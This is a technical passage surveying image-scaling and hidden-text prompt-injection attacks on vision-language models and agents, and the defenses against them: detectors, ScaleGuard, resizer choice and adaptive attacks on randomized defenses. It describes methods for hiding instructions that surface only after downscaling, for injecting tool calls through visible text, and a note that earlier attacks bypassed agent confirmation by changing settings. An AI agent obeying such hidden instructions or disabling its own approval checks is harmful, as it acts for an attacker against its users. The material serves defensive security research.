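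Attackers can also bypass the confirmation request. Trail of Bits notes that earlier attacks on coding agents did this by changing the settings of the agent's environment. The model therefore must not be able to change the setting that controls approval.

*Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the abstract of a talk on the same research, recommends a stricter design called the action selector pattern. The model can only choose from a fixed list of actions, and it doesn't receive their results, so an instruction hidden in a retrieved file never reaches it. But the model also can't use what it finds to plan a next step, which is the main purpose of many agents. The talk extends the problem to audio processing and to dithering, which imitates missing colors with patterns of dots. Unlike a better image resizer, a limit on actions would also defend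 against attacks through those routes.

### Detectors for scaling attacks

A detector leaves the resizer unchanged and looks for signs of manipulation. Detection is useful when a company can't replace a component, or when it wants to search an existing image collection and identify the attacker. In a 2023 study, Quiring and colleagues compared 19 detector variants and found that several simple ones worked well against ordinary scaling attacks.

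One method shrinks the image, enlarges the result to the original size, and compares it with the upload. The enlarged copy of a clean image is slightly blurred, while that of an attack image shows the payload.

In the earlier example at β = 4, raising one pixel in each 16-pixel block by 120 grey levels changed the image by 30 grey levels RMS (a PSNR of 18.6 dB). If nearest-neighbor scaling then shrinks and re-enlarges the image, all 16 pixels in the block take the altered pixel's value. In an evenly colored area, 15 of them differ from the upload by 120 grey levels. That is an RMS difference of 116 grey levels (6.8 dB), almost four times the change the attacker made.

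A second method examines the image's frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly each frequency is present. The altered pixels form a regular grid, which produces sharp peaks at predictable places. When software shrinks an image from 896 to 224 pixels per side, the peaks lie at multiples of 224 steps from the center of the spectrum, and the detector checks only those places. An older detector counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum and did no better than guessing, because ordinary photographs can have peaks too.

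A third method repairs the image with the selective median filter described earlier and checks how much the repair changed it.

The researchers tested the detectors on 585 attack images for each of seven combinations of library and scaling method, plus 585 clean photographs. They used half of each set to choose a threshold that gave 1% false alarms and measured the results on the other half. They tested attacks that replaced the whole picture, attacks that added a faint overlay (the payload made up 30% of the shrunken image), and attacks that added a small mark such as a black square. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

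| Detector | Whole picture replaced | Faint overlay | Small mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum, position of peaks | 100% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Spectrum, strength of peaks | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Median repair, compared by structure | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Shrink and re-enlarge, compared by PSNR | 98.5% | at most 60% | 49.7% |

The last two columns matter most for VLMs because a written instruction may cover only part of an image, and a model might read it at low contrast. For small marks, comparing the image with a shrunken and re-enlarged copy was close to guessing because most of the image had not changed. Checking the image patch by patch raised the accuracy to about 76%.

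A false alarm rate of 1% can also be a problem. If one upload in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms for every attack. Combining four detectors by majority vote removed all errors in the test with whole pictures, but for small marks the same approach reached only 86%.

The spectrum detectors did best in this table but failed against an attacker who planned for them, so Quiring and colleagues recommend combining them with the other methods. The team tested only resizers they considered vulnerable, which excluded area scaling and Pillow's wide kernels.

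### Comparing what a model reads at different sizes

These detectors look for traces of a scaling attack. But a scale-dependent image does not need altered pixels at regular intervals, so a detector has to look at the content. ScaleGuard, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in November 2026 as a defense against their own attack, compares the text a VLM reads in different versions of the same image.

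The software makes one view at 512 × 512 pixels and nine smaller ones, one for each combination of three sizes (256, 128 and 64 pixels per side) and three scaling methods (area, bicubic and Lanczos). It rejects the image if text missing from the large view appears consistently in the small ones. The text must appear consistently because a VLM can misread a texture as a word in a single small view.

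Zhao and colleagues set the detector's thresholds on 30 attack images and 30 clean ones, then tested it on images made from other scene descriptions. For the adaptive test, they gave the attacker access to the finished detector. They selected eight images that had evaded it, retrained the image generator on them for one round, and produced new attack images from descriptions that neither side had used before.

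| Test | Attack images | ASR without ScaleGuard | ASR with ScaleGuard | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of ScaleGuard | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% | 0 of 70 |
| One round of adaptation | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 0 of 40 |

In the first test, 43 attack images worked without ScaleGuard and 17 still worked with it. Filtering and random masking had almost no effect on the same kind of attack, so comparing views clearly helps. But about two in five working attacks got through, which is too many for ScaleGuard to be the only protection.

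ScaleGuard rejected 27.5% of the adaptive attacker's images, down from 40% in the first test, so the attacker did learn to avoid it. The ASR still fell because fewer of the new images worked even without the defense. Of the 17 that did, 6 (35%) got through, which is effectively the same as the earlier 40% given such small numbers. The lower ASR therefore doesn't mean that adaptation makes attackers weaker. An attacker with more than eight examples and more than one round might find images that evade the detector and still work.

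The results also depend on what counts as reading the payload. The main test accepted partial matches. When an exact match was required, ScaleGuard reduced the ASR from 15.7% to 5.7% in the first test and from 17.5% to 7.5% in the adaptive one. The second reduction is based on only seven working attacks and could be due to chance.

The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the samples were small. Zero rejections among 70 clean images is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%, and zero among 40 with a rate of up to about 7%. The clean images were counterparts of the attack images, so they don't represent the screenshots, scanned forms and photographs that people upload.

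Zhao and colleagues did not test ScaleGuard on scaling attacks. Its fixed sizes could be a weakness there, because the payload in a scaling attack appears fully only at the size and with the resizing method the attacker planned for. A version designed for these attacks would have to include the exact image the model receives as one of its views.

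## Does the payload lie above or below the filter's cutoff?

ScaleGuard compares what a model reads at several sizes because a filter alone can't stop a scale-dependent image. An ideal low-pass filter with its cutoff at the Nyquist limit of the smaller image removes all finer detail and leaves the coarser structure unchanged. It can therefore stop attacks that rely on aliasing, but not a payload that is already part of the coarse structure.

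### What sampling theory settles

The table shows the fraction of contrast that remains in stripes of different widths after filtering at β = 4, where the cutoff is 8 source pixels per stripe cycle. The values for area scaling come from the formula for a plain average of four pixels.

| Stripes repeat every | Area scaling | Ideal filter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0% | 0% |
| 5 pixels | 25% | 0% |
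| 10 pixels | 77% | 100% |
| 16 pixels | 91% | 100% |
| 32 pixels | 98% | 100% |

No real resizer can match the ideal filter, because its kernel would need to be infinitely wide. Area scaling comes closest where it matters most for security, because it completely removes stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the spacing of the altered pixels in a scaling attack at this ratio. The payload then affects only the average of each block, leaving the one-sixteenth trace calculated earlier. An ideal filter would leave the same trace, because the coarse structure of the full-size image also contains a faint copy of the payload.

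With an ideal filter, the model receives only coarse-scale content that was already in the upload. Whether a person would notice that content in the upload depends on human perception, which sampling theory doesn't cover.

### Why shrinking reveals a hidden message

The hybrid images described earlier change with viewing distance. In an example from *Hybrid images* (Oliva, Torralba and Schyns, 2006), faces look sad from nearby, but their expressions change when the viewer steps back a few meters. From farther away, the picture takes up less of the field of view and the eye can't resolve its fine detail. Brady and Oliva point out that a natural image loses its meaning when it becomes blurry, whereas a hybrid image takes on a different one.

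Shrinking an image has the same effect on what a model receives. Suppose a row of eight pixels has the brightness values 170, 50, 170, 50, 200, 80, 200 and 80. Neighboring pixels differ by up to 120 grey levels, and this texture masks the payload, which is a step of 30 levels between the left half and the right half. Area scaling at β = 4 gives 110 and 140, which removes the texture but keeps the full step. Nearest-neighbor scaling gives 170 and 200, which is the same step, so replacing it with area scaling does not weaken the payload in this example.

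Changing the contrast of the whole image doesn't help in the same way, because it strengthens or weakens the payload and the texture together. Li and colleagues tried to imitate squinting by adjusting the brightness and contrast of an image containing the words "New York", but almost none of these attempts made the words readable to the models.

Such images are also becoming easier to make. Peng and colleagues note that image generators give users more control over coarse structure, and that fonts for hiding content this way are now a product. Their remedy is to train a model further so that it can read the hidden text in the original image rather than a smaller copy. This would help a content moderation system find the text, but it wouldn't by itself protect an agent from a hidden instruction, because the agent would then read the instruction at every size.

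### SISS: written instructions in the coarse structure

In the scale-induced semantic shift (SISS) attack, Zhao and colleagues applied this effect to written instructions. They combined 30 instructions with 10 richly textured scenes, such as a woven basket, a coral reef and a snow-covered forest, to make 300 test cases. An image generator drew each scene so that its coarse structure formed the letters of the instruction.

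The researchers used the open model Qwen2.5-VL as a stand-in for the models they wanted to attack, whose weights and preprocessing they could not access. They trained the generator on images in which Qwen2.5-VL missed the instruction at 512 × 512 pixels but found it at 64 × 64. The share of new images that passed this check rose from 30% to 65% over the first rounds. The researchers finalized the 300 test images before sending any of them to the target models.

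They shrank each image with Lanczos scaling and asked four closed models to describe the original and the smaller version, including any text. Another model compared the descriptions with the hidden instruction, without receiving the image. As before, an attack counted as successful if the target model reported the instruction only in the smaller version.

| Output size | β | Average ASR | Range across the four models |
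|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% | 54.3–62.7% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% | 7.0–30.7% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% | at most 10.7% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% | at most 10.7% |

The four models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An existing generator for embedding patterns in pictures reached an average success rate of 41.08% at 64 pixels, so much of the effect doesn't require special training. A fourth round of training lowered the success rate on all four models, from about 58% to 39% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

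The decline at larger output sizes can be explained by texture that continues to mask the letters. The letters themselves are still present, since any coarse enough to survive at 64 pixels also survive at 224. At β = 8, the cutoff removes patterns that repeat more often than every 16 source pixels, but at β = 2.3 it removes only those that repeat more often than about every 5, so most of the texture remains at 224 pixels. This explanation is inferred from sampling theory, but it agrees with Peng and colleagues' earlier finding that stronger low-pass filtering made such text easier for a model to read.

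The results also don't show how well the attack would work with larger uploads. Every source image was 512 pixels wide, so the resizing ratio and the output size changed together. An image 1,792 pixels wide that shrinks to 224 has the same ratio of 8 as the main test, but its larger output has room for more detailed letters. The 6.85% average is therefore not an upper limit for every model with a 224-pixel input. Whole-image copies in tiled systems deserve particular attention because their ratio can exceed 8 for a 4K screenshot.

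#### From reading to acting

In the web-agent test, the agents worked in a 1,920 × 1,080-pixel browser window that displayed each image at its original size of 512 × 512 pixels. Zhao and colleagues told the agents to look for hidden text and then complete a task with the controls on the page.

| Agent | Reported the instruction: baseline | Reported the instruction: SISS | Took a related action: baseline | Took a related action: SISS |
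|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.3% | 67.7% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 30.3% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

Each agent was tested on 300 cases, so the last two columns correspond to a rise from 7 to 12 cases for Gemini 3 Flash and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o. Differences this small could be due to chance. The reporting rates are clearer, but they probably overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because few users ask an agent to search a picture for hidden text.

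#### Why ordinary filters had no effect

Zhao and colleagues tested filters on a separate set of 100 images with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This test counted partial matches as successes, so its rates are not comparable with the 58.75% from the main test.

| Processing | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Area scaling | 67% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 67% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75, then area scaling | 69% |
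| Gaussian low-pass filter | 67% |
| Random masking, majority of five copies | 68% |

The small differences don't reflect a slight protective effect. With area scaling, for example, 3 of the 68 successful attacks stopped working, but 2 images that had failed began to work.

The payload survived the Gaussian filter because the blur was too weak, with a standard deviation of only one pixel. By calculation, it leaves at least 93% of the contrast of any horizontal or vertical stripes that a 64-pixel output can show. Reducing stripes that repeat every 32 source pixels to a tenth of their contrast would require a standard deviation of about 11 pixels. A blur that strong would also erase ordinary lettering of the same size, because a hidden instruction and a real headline can't be distinguished by frequency.

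### Adversarial perturbations on both sides of the cutoff

A scaling attack needs fine detail and a scale-dependent image needs coarse structure, but an adversarial perturbation can use either. If all of the perturbation's frequencies lie below the cutoff, an ideal filter leaves it unchanged. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which perturbations restricted to low frequencies transferred better to models the attacker could not inspect.

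FRA-Attack optimizes a perturbation on three open image encoders, then uses it against closed models. It repeatedly calculates which pixel changes would bring the image closer to a chosen target photograph, and gives less weight to finer patterns in those changes. The reasoning is that fine patterns mostly exploit peculiarities of the open encoders, while coarser ones are more likely to work on other models.

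With a limit of 16 grey levels per color value, the attack succeeded in 44.5% of 1,000 cases on GPT-5.4, 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6. A case counted as a success if a judge model rated the description of the altered image similar enough to a description of the target photograph.

Yuan and colleagues then applied three simple defenses to 100 of the image pairs. They measured the undefended rates below in another test in the same study, using the same attack settings.

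| Processing | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 43% | 55% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80% | 48% | 55% |
| Center crop, then enlargement | 83% | 59% | 63% |
| Gaussian blur | 29% | 3% | 22% |

JPEG compression gave almost no protection against this attack, although the same setting had stopped most of the CrossMPI attacks. Yuan and colleagues attribute the resistance to the attack's shift toward lower frequencies. However, M-Attack-V2, an earlier attack without that shift, also did about as well under JPEG compression as with no defense. The shift may help, but it can't be the main reason both attacks survive.

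The blur's effectiveness is harder to reconcile with a low-frequency attack. The blur had a standard deviation of only half a pixel, which by calculation leaves 94% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 8 pixels and 57% of the contrast of the finest possible stripes. Since such a mild blur stopped most of the attacks, the perturbations must still have depended heavily on fine detail.

Moving a perturbation to lower frequencies can also make the attack less effective. In a test on six models, giving somewhat less weight to fine patterns raised the average success rate from 62.8% to 69.0%, but reducing that weight much further lowered the rate to 53.5%. FRA-Attack thus shows that attackers can rely less on fine detail, but not that they can abandon it without losing effectiveness.

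A filter applied before downscaling would not have acted on these images, because they were only 224 × 224 pixels and most current services have no reason to shrink images that small.

### Text that anyone can read

Attacks that use visible text need neither aliasing nor an optimized texture. In *Repeat-After-Me*, the attacker adds a line of text across the top of a scanned document, and the user asks an ordinary question about the document. The added line supplies the beginning of the answer the attacker wants, such as a command to use a particular tool. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right details.

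The researchers optimized attacks without any defense in place, then tested two kinds of image processing on them. One saved the image as a low-quality JPEG, and the other halved its resolution, then enlarged it. They also tried a defense that doesn't depend on filtering, in which a separate model extracts the text and the prompt marks it as untrusted.

| Defense | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
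|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Low-quality JPEG | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Half resolution, then enlargement | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Compression and shrinking can damage this payload because the thin strokes of small letters are partly fine detail. The same processing also damages the document's own small print. Larger letters would survive better but would be more conspicuous.

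How much a filter must degrade the injected text to stop the attack depends on the model. When the researchers set the text in 8-pixel letters, the attack succeeded in 5% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 7% on Claude Opus 4.7, but 76% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lowering the contrast until the line's background nearly matched the page reduced the success rate to zero on the first two models but left it at 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resizer determines which frequencies remain, but some models can read text from much weaker traces than others. A filter that protects one model may therefore fail when the developer switches to another.

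### When resizing removes real content

A filter that keeps false detail out of the shrunken image also removes real detail. AliasForge, software that Cakiroglu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, relies on this removal to build the image pairs described earlier. The two images in each pair have different correct answers but become identical after resizing.

Under area scaling, equal and opposite changes to neighboring pixels cancel. If the resizer averages pixels in pairs, a row of 160, 80, 160 and 80 gives the same output as a row of four 120s. The two rows differ by the repeating pattern (1, −1) multiplied by 40.

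Such patterns always exist in principle. A row of n pixels produces only n/β output values, so there are more pixels to change than values to keep fixed. If the matrix K contains the resizer's weights and v is a change to the source row, the changes that leave the output alone are the solutions of

Kv = 0.

The set of these solutions is the null space of K. For an image, the entries of v must also be whole numbers, and they must lie between −255 and 255 because two brightness values can differ by at most 255.

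#### An example with bicubic scaling

Bicubic scaling uses unequal weights and overlapping windows, so the changes have to cancel in several windows at once. At β = 2, Pillow's kernel spans eight source pixels, with weights −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3, each divided by 256. Cakiroglu and colleagues use the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1). The kernel moves two pixels at a time, so it can overlap the four changed pixels in five ways. The table shows one of the two possible alignments and omits the division by 256.

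| Weights on the four changed pixels | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, −3, −9 | −9 + 9 = 0 |
| −3, −9, 29, 111 | −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0 |
| 29, 111, 111, 29 | 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0 |
| 111, 29, −9, −3 | 111 − 87 − 27 + 3 = 0 |
| −9, −3, 0, 0 | −9 + 9 = 0 |

The attacker can multiply the pattern to make it more visible. Cakiroglu and colleagues used a factor of 20, which changes the four pixels by 20, −60, 60 and −20 grey levels. Repeating the pattern along selected rows forms bands that a person can count. The bands consist of rapid changes from pixel to pixel, so they disappear in the shrunken image.

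#### Which resizers allow it

Whether an attacker can use the null space depends on how large the entries in its patterns are. For each filter and ratio, the next table gives the largest entry in a pattern the researchers found. "None" means they proved that no pattern of the kind they construct fits within the range of pixel values.

| Filter | β = 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.01 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
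| Box | unresolved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | none | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicubic | none | 3 | 13 | none | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Lanczos | none | none | none | none | unresolved | 35 | 16 |

Box and area scaling are identical at whole-number ratios, so the same method best prevents an attacker from adding a picture and makes it easiest to hide a detail. Both results come from its equal weights, which give each pixel little influence but let opposite changes cancel out.

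Of the 20 VLM resizing configurations mentioned earlier, 17 allowed the construction. All 17 had whole-number ratios: 11 had β = 2, three had β = 3, two had β = 4 and one had β = 6. The other three configurations had ratios of 1.5 or 2.5. Four of the 20 used image sizes that the processor would not use by default, so the count shows what the resizers allow at the stated sizes, not how often the problem occurs in normal use.

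#### What happens to the model's answers

Cakiroglu and colleagues built 45 image pairs for three models, and preprocessing made the two images in every pair identical. One model receives nine tiles and a small copy of the whole image, so the changes had to cancel at both β = 2 and β = 6. None of the 147 control attempts, which used patterns outside the null space or avoided downscaling, produced identical inputs.

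If the question has a yes-or-no answer that differs between the two images, no model can average more than 50% on the pair. Asking the model to think longer or look again can't help, because it never received the missing detail. Returning to the original file can help, but only if the software retrieves the part of the image that contains the detail. On 80 pairs, giving the model a higher-resolution crop from the center improved its accuracy on 13, made no difference on 60 and reduced it on 7.

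Exact collisions are unlikely by accident. None of the 200 ordinary benchmark images the researchers examined had an original size that gave a whole-number ratio. After they resized the images to 896 × 896 pixels, the construction worked on 48, and the marks were clearly legible on only 8. An attacker can choose a suitable image and size, but JPEG compression on the way to the model can break the match. Random resizing should break it too, because each pair is built for one exact resizing operation.

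However, an attacker may not need an exact match, because two slightly different inputs could lead a particular model to the same answer. The three configurations that ruled out the construction may therefore not be safe against attempts to hide a detail.

### How to settle the question for a given product

A product's developer can find out which side of the cutoff a payload is on by giving the model the same image in three forms: at full resolution, shrunk by the product's own resizer, and shrunk to the same size with a nearly ideal low-pass filter. The developer needs to repeat each test several times because a model's answers vary.

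| Full resolution | Product's resizer | Nearly ideal filter | What the result indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | Attack works | Attack fails | The attack relies on aliasing, and a better resizer can stop it |
| Attack fails | Attack works | Attack works | The payload is in the coarse structure, so the product needs another defense |
| Attack works | Attack works | Attack works | The attack does not need resizing |

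The test has to include every resizing step, from the application's image library to the small whole-image copy in a tiled system. It should also cover the largest upload the product accepts, because β is highest there and the resizer removes the most masking texture and the most real detail.

Hidden details require a separate check because the model doesn't receive them. AliasForge can analyze a resizer without having the model's weights or sending it images, but it needs the exact kernel and image sizes. Usually only the company has all of this information for a commercial service. Outside researchers can run the full-resolution test where a service accepts images without shrinking them, but they have to infer the resizing method from the outputs, as Trail of Bits did with its test patterns.

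## Does the defense hold against an attacker who knows it?

Giving a model three versions of one image shows how that attack works, but not whether an attacker who knew about a new resizer would find a different image that gets through. For scaling attacks on area scaling, researchers can largely settle this with arithmetic. For adversarial perturbations, they have to search for a working attack, and a failed search may mean only that the defense made the weakness harder to find.

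*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) tested networks that label every pixel of an image. Transforming the input made these networks markedly more robust when the attack ignored the transformation, but only marginally more robust when the attack took it into account.

### How a defense can hide a weakness

An attacker with access to a model usually builds a perturbation by following the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a slight change in each color value would affect the model's output. The attacker changes every value a little in the direction that helps the attack, calculates a new gradient, and repeats this many times. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that many defenses worked only because they made the gradient useless, an effect they named obfuscated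 gradients. Images that fool the model still exist, but following the gradient doesn't find them.

As a simple example, suppose software reduces an image to 16 brightness levels by rounding every value to the nearest multiple of 17. All values from 94 to 110 then become 102. A pixel with a value of 100 has a gradient of zero, because a slight change in either direction doesn't affect the output. An attacker who relied on that gradient would leave the pixel alone, although raising its value by 11 would raise the output by 17. JPEG compression causes the same difficulty because it also rounds numbers.

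In Athalye and colleagues' backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the image through the real defense to get the model's output, but replaces the defense with a smooth stand-in when calculating the gradient. Most filters return an image close to the original, so the simplest stand-in returns the image unchanged. If g is the filter, f is the model and x is the image, the attacker calculates the gradient of f at g(x) and uses it as the gradient of f(g(x)) at x. Each step is slightly wrong, but the search still makes progress over many steps.

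Random defenses need a different remedy, because the gradient for one random crop may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimizes the average result. At each step, the attacker draws several random transformations t, calculates a gradient for each, and follows their average, which works because

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where E is the average over the defense's random choices and ∇ is the gradient. The attacker needs to know the range of possible transformations, but not which one the software will pick.

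### The defenses that fell in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses without certificates from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially. Three of the seven change the image before the classifier receives it in ways that resemble the defenses proposed for VLMs:

| Defense | Test images | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
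|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Strongest of five input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which repairs images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Three of the five input transformations were cropping with rescaling, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels. The other two rebuilt parts of the image, one by filling in randomly dropped pixels and the other by replacing small patches with patches from clean images. EOT alone defeated cropping, and BPDA alone defeated JPEG compression and reduced brightness levels. The two rebuilding methods are both random and non-differentiable, so the attack on them combined BPDA with EOT.

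Random resizing failed even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten random runs. The attacker could change each color value by at most 8 grey levels. Xie and colleagues had optimized their strongest attack against 21 fixed patterns, and the images overfitted to those patterns. Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids this overfitting by drawing new patterns at every step.

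In the original results with 21 patterns, the iterative attack did much less damage than the cruder single-step attack. This was already a warning sign, because an attack that can take many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step. When it does worse, its search has probably become stuck.

Adversarial training, which changes the model's weights and not the image, held up better. One version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it obfuscated gradients.

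Area scaling doesn't depend on obfuscated gradients, because an attacker can calculate the gradient of a plain average exactly. Certificates also avoid this problem, because they don't infer robustness from an attack's failure to find an adversarial example.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

After attacks defeated random resizing, some researchers tried using many more transformations. The best-known attempt was the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues introduced in 2019. It applies randomly selected transformations in random order, each with random settings. They reported accuracy under attack 24 times that of earlier defenses. To test it, they used BPDA and trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation.

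Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT because the original code was not public. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and allowed changes of up to 16 grey levels. The attacks below differ only in how they calculate the gradient.

| Gradient used by the attacker | Accuracy of BaRT |
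|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Mostly trained imitations, as in the original evaluation | 52.3% |
| Every transformation treated as if it did nothing | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% |

The corrected accuracy is less than half of what the original method gives. Attacks that ignored the transformations even worked better than attacks that imitated them with neural networks. One likely reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depended only on source pixels fewer than 11 positions away. A crop can move parts of a 224-pixel image much farther than that, so the network couldn't reproduce it. BPDA had exposed weak defenses in 2018, but these poor approximations made BaRT look strong against it.

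BaRT's designers might have picked the wrong settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defense of this type that they could. They used only transformations with exact gradients, and they ran an automated search to tune how often and how strongly to apply each one. The defense's accuracy without an attack was 89.0%.

| Attack on the tuned defense | Accuracy on Imagenette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
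|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, a standard automated benchmark, with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

The improved attack still uses random samples but handles the noise in their gradients better. It averages the model's raw outputs before scoring them, gives more weight to the parts of the gradient that tend to carry over between networks, and uses an optimizer that smooths the steps over time. The optimizer alone reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes together, without the optimizer, reduced it to 51%. A defender who tested only with AutoAttack would have reported more than 13 times the accuracy that remained under the improved attack.

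The smaller gap on CIFAR-10 shows that a standard test isn't always far off. But on CIFAR-10 the random defense was also weaker than ordinary adversarial training, a simpler method without random transformations, which kept 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 37% on Imagenette.

### Why more randomness does not solve the problem

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether attackers had needed EOT by repeating earlier attacks on five random defenses with only one random sample per step. With smaller steps or more of them, the attacks still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. The attack on random resizing and padding succeeded every time with 200 gradient calculations, compared with 30,000 in the earlier evaluation. Each step uses a new random transformation, so an attack with many steps averages over the transformations even without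 EOT.

More randomness can defeat such a simple attack, but it also makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. Developers usually respond by retraining the model on transformed images or by taking a vote over several random copies. Both steps make the model more invariant, meaning its answer depends less on the random choice. If the answer no longer depends on that choice, the randomness gives no protection, and the attacker can proceed as if against the original model.

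The study proves this for a simple case in which the input is a single number instead of an image. Inputs from the two classes follow bell curves centered on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The defense adds a random number with an average of 1 to the input. The values below come from the study's formulas, with a standard deviation of 1 for the random number and an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5.

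| Version | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random number added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Random number added, classifier adjusted | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Adjusted classifier, vote over many copies | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The last column is the study's measure of robustness. By that measure, randomness helps a little, but the benefit disappears as the classifier recovers its accuracy. The third column is less favorable because it counts all inputs. In this example, the random number never raises accuracy under attack, and it lowers accuracy when there is no vote. Images are far more complicated, but the table shows why a study should report both measures.

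The same tension probably affects VLMs. Many accept images of different sizes and shapes, so slightly resizing an image at random should rarely change their answers, including the wrong answers an attacker wants.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) converted random defenses into deterministic versions. Robustness did not fall, so the protection had come from effects of the defenses other than randomness. This fits the earlier finding that the selective random filter works because its average is a nearly uniform kernel.

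### Attacking the resizer and the model together

The defenses above were designed against adversarial perturbations. Most defenses against scaling attacks were tested only with complete hidden pictures. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz instead hid small perturbations in the resizing step. This defeated four of five defenses, all except the random filter.

The attacker can only submit images and observe the predicted label. Such attacks try random noise to learn which changes lead toward a wrong label. With a narrow kernel, however, most noise added to a large image lands on pixels that the resizer ignores. The researchers therefore sampled the noise at the small size and worked out which changes to the large image would produce it, which concentrated the search on the pixels that the resizer uses.

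The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 672 × 672 pixels, which OpenCV's bilinear scaling reduced to 224 × 224 for the classifier. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with one search method. Every row has the same limit on the change to the image, about 0.7 grey levels RMS.

| Attack | 10,000 queries | 15,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the small image, without use of the resizer | 33% | 45% | 53% |
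| On the large image, using the resizer | 74% | 88% | 90% |
| Using the resizer, with the median filter in place | 39% | 58% | 67% |
| The same, without an adjustment for the median | 19% | 30% | 34% |

At 20,000 queries, the weak resizer raised the attacker's success rate from 53% to 90%. The median filter removed more than half, but not all, of that advantage. A second search method gave similar results, with 52%, 86% and 59% in the first three rows.

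#### Why the median filter stops a picture but not a perturbation

The median filter protects a pixel by making the attacker change many of its neighbors. The number depends on how far the attacker wants to move the median. For example, a window of nine pixels with the values 96 to 104 has a median of 100.

To raise the median from 100 to 220, as a payload might require, the attacker has to set five of the nine pixels to 220, an RMS change of 88 grey levels over the window. Raising it to 102 instead only requires setting the pixels with values of 100 and 101 to 102, an RMS change of about 0.7. The small shift therefore takes 0.37 grey levels of RMS change for each grey level gained, compared with 0.73 for the large one. With a plain average, this ratio can't fall below 1 for either shift.

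The attacker generally has to change only the pixels whose values lie between the current median and the desired one. A perturbation needs smaller shifts in the median than a new picture usually does, so the attacker has fewer pixels to change. Quiring and colleagues' adaptive tests of the filter used complete pictures as payloads, so their results don't show that the filter is weaker against perturbations.

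The last row of the table shows how easily an evaluation could have missed it too. The search normally keeps pushing a pixel in one direction until the label changes. Once the pixel's value is no longer near the middle of the values in the window, pushing it further has no effect on the median, so the attack wastes queries and visibly changes the image for no gain. The researchers solved this by calculating the direction with a weighted average of the middle values instead of the median. Without that adjustment, the filtered system would have appeared safer than one whose attacker ignores the resizer.

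#### What happened to the detectors

The other three defeated defenses were detectors. One shrinks and re-enlarges the image, one applies a filter that keeps the darkest pixel in each neighborhood, and one counts peaks in the frequency spectrum. The first two flag an image that differs greatly from its processed copy, but a small perturbation doesn't cause a large difference. The third missed the attack images because their spectra lacked the peaks that a hidden picture produces. These tests came before detectors that check for peaks at predictable positions.

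In this study, a defense counts as defeated if the attacker still gained an advantage from the resizing step. Even a successful defense would not have made the classifier safe, since more than half of the attacks worked without any help from the resizer.

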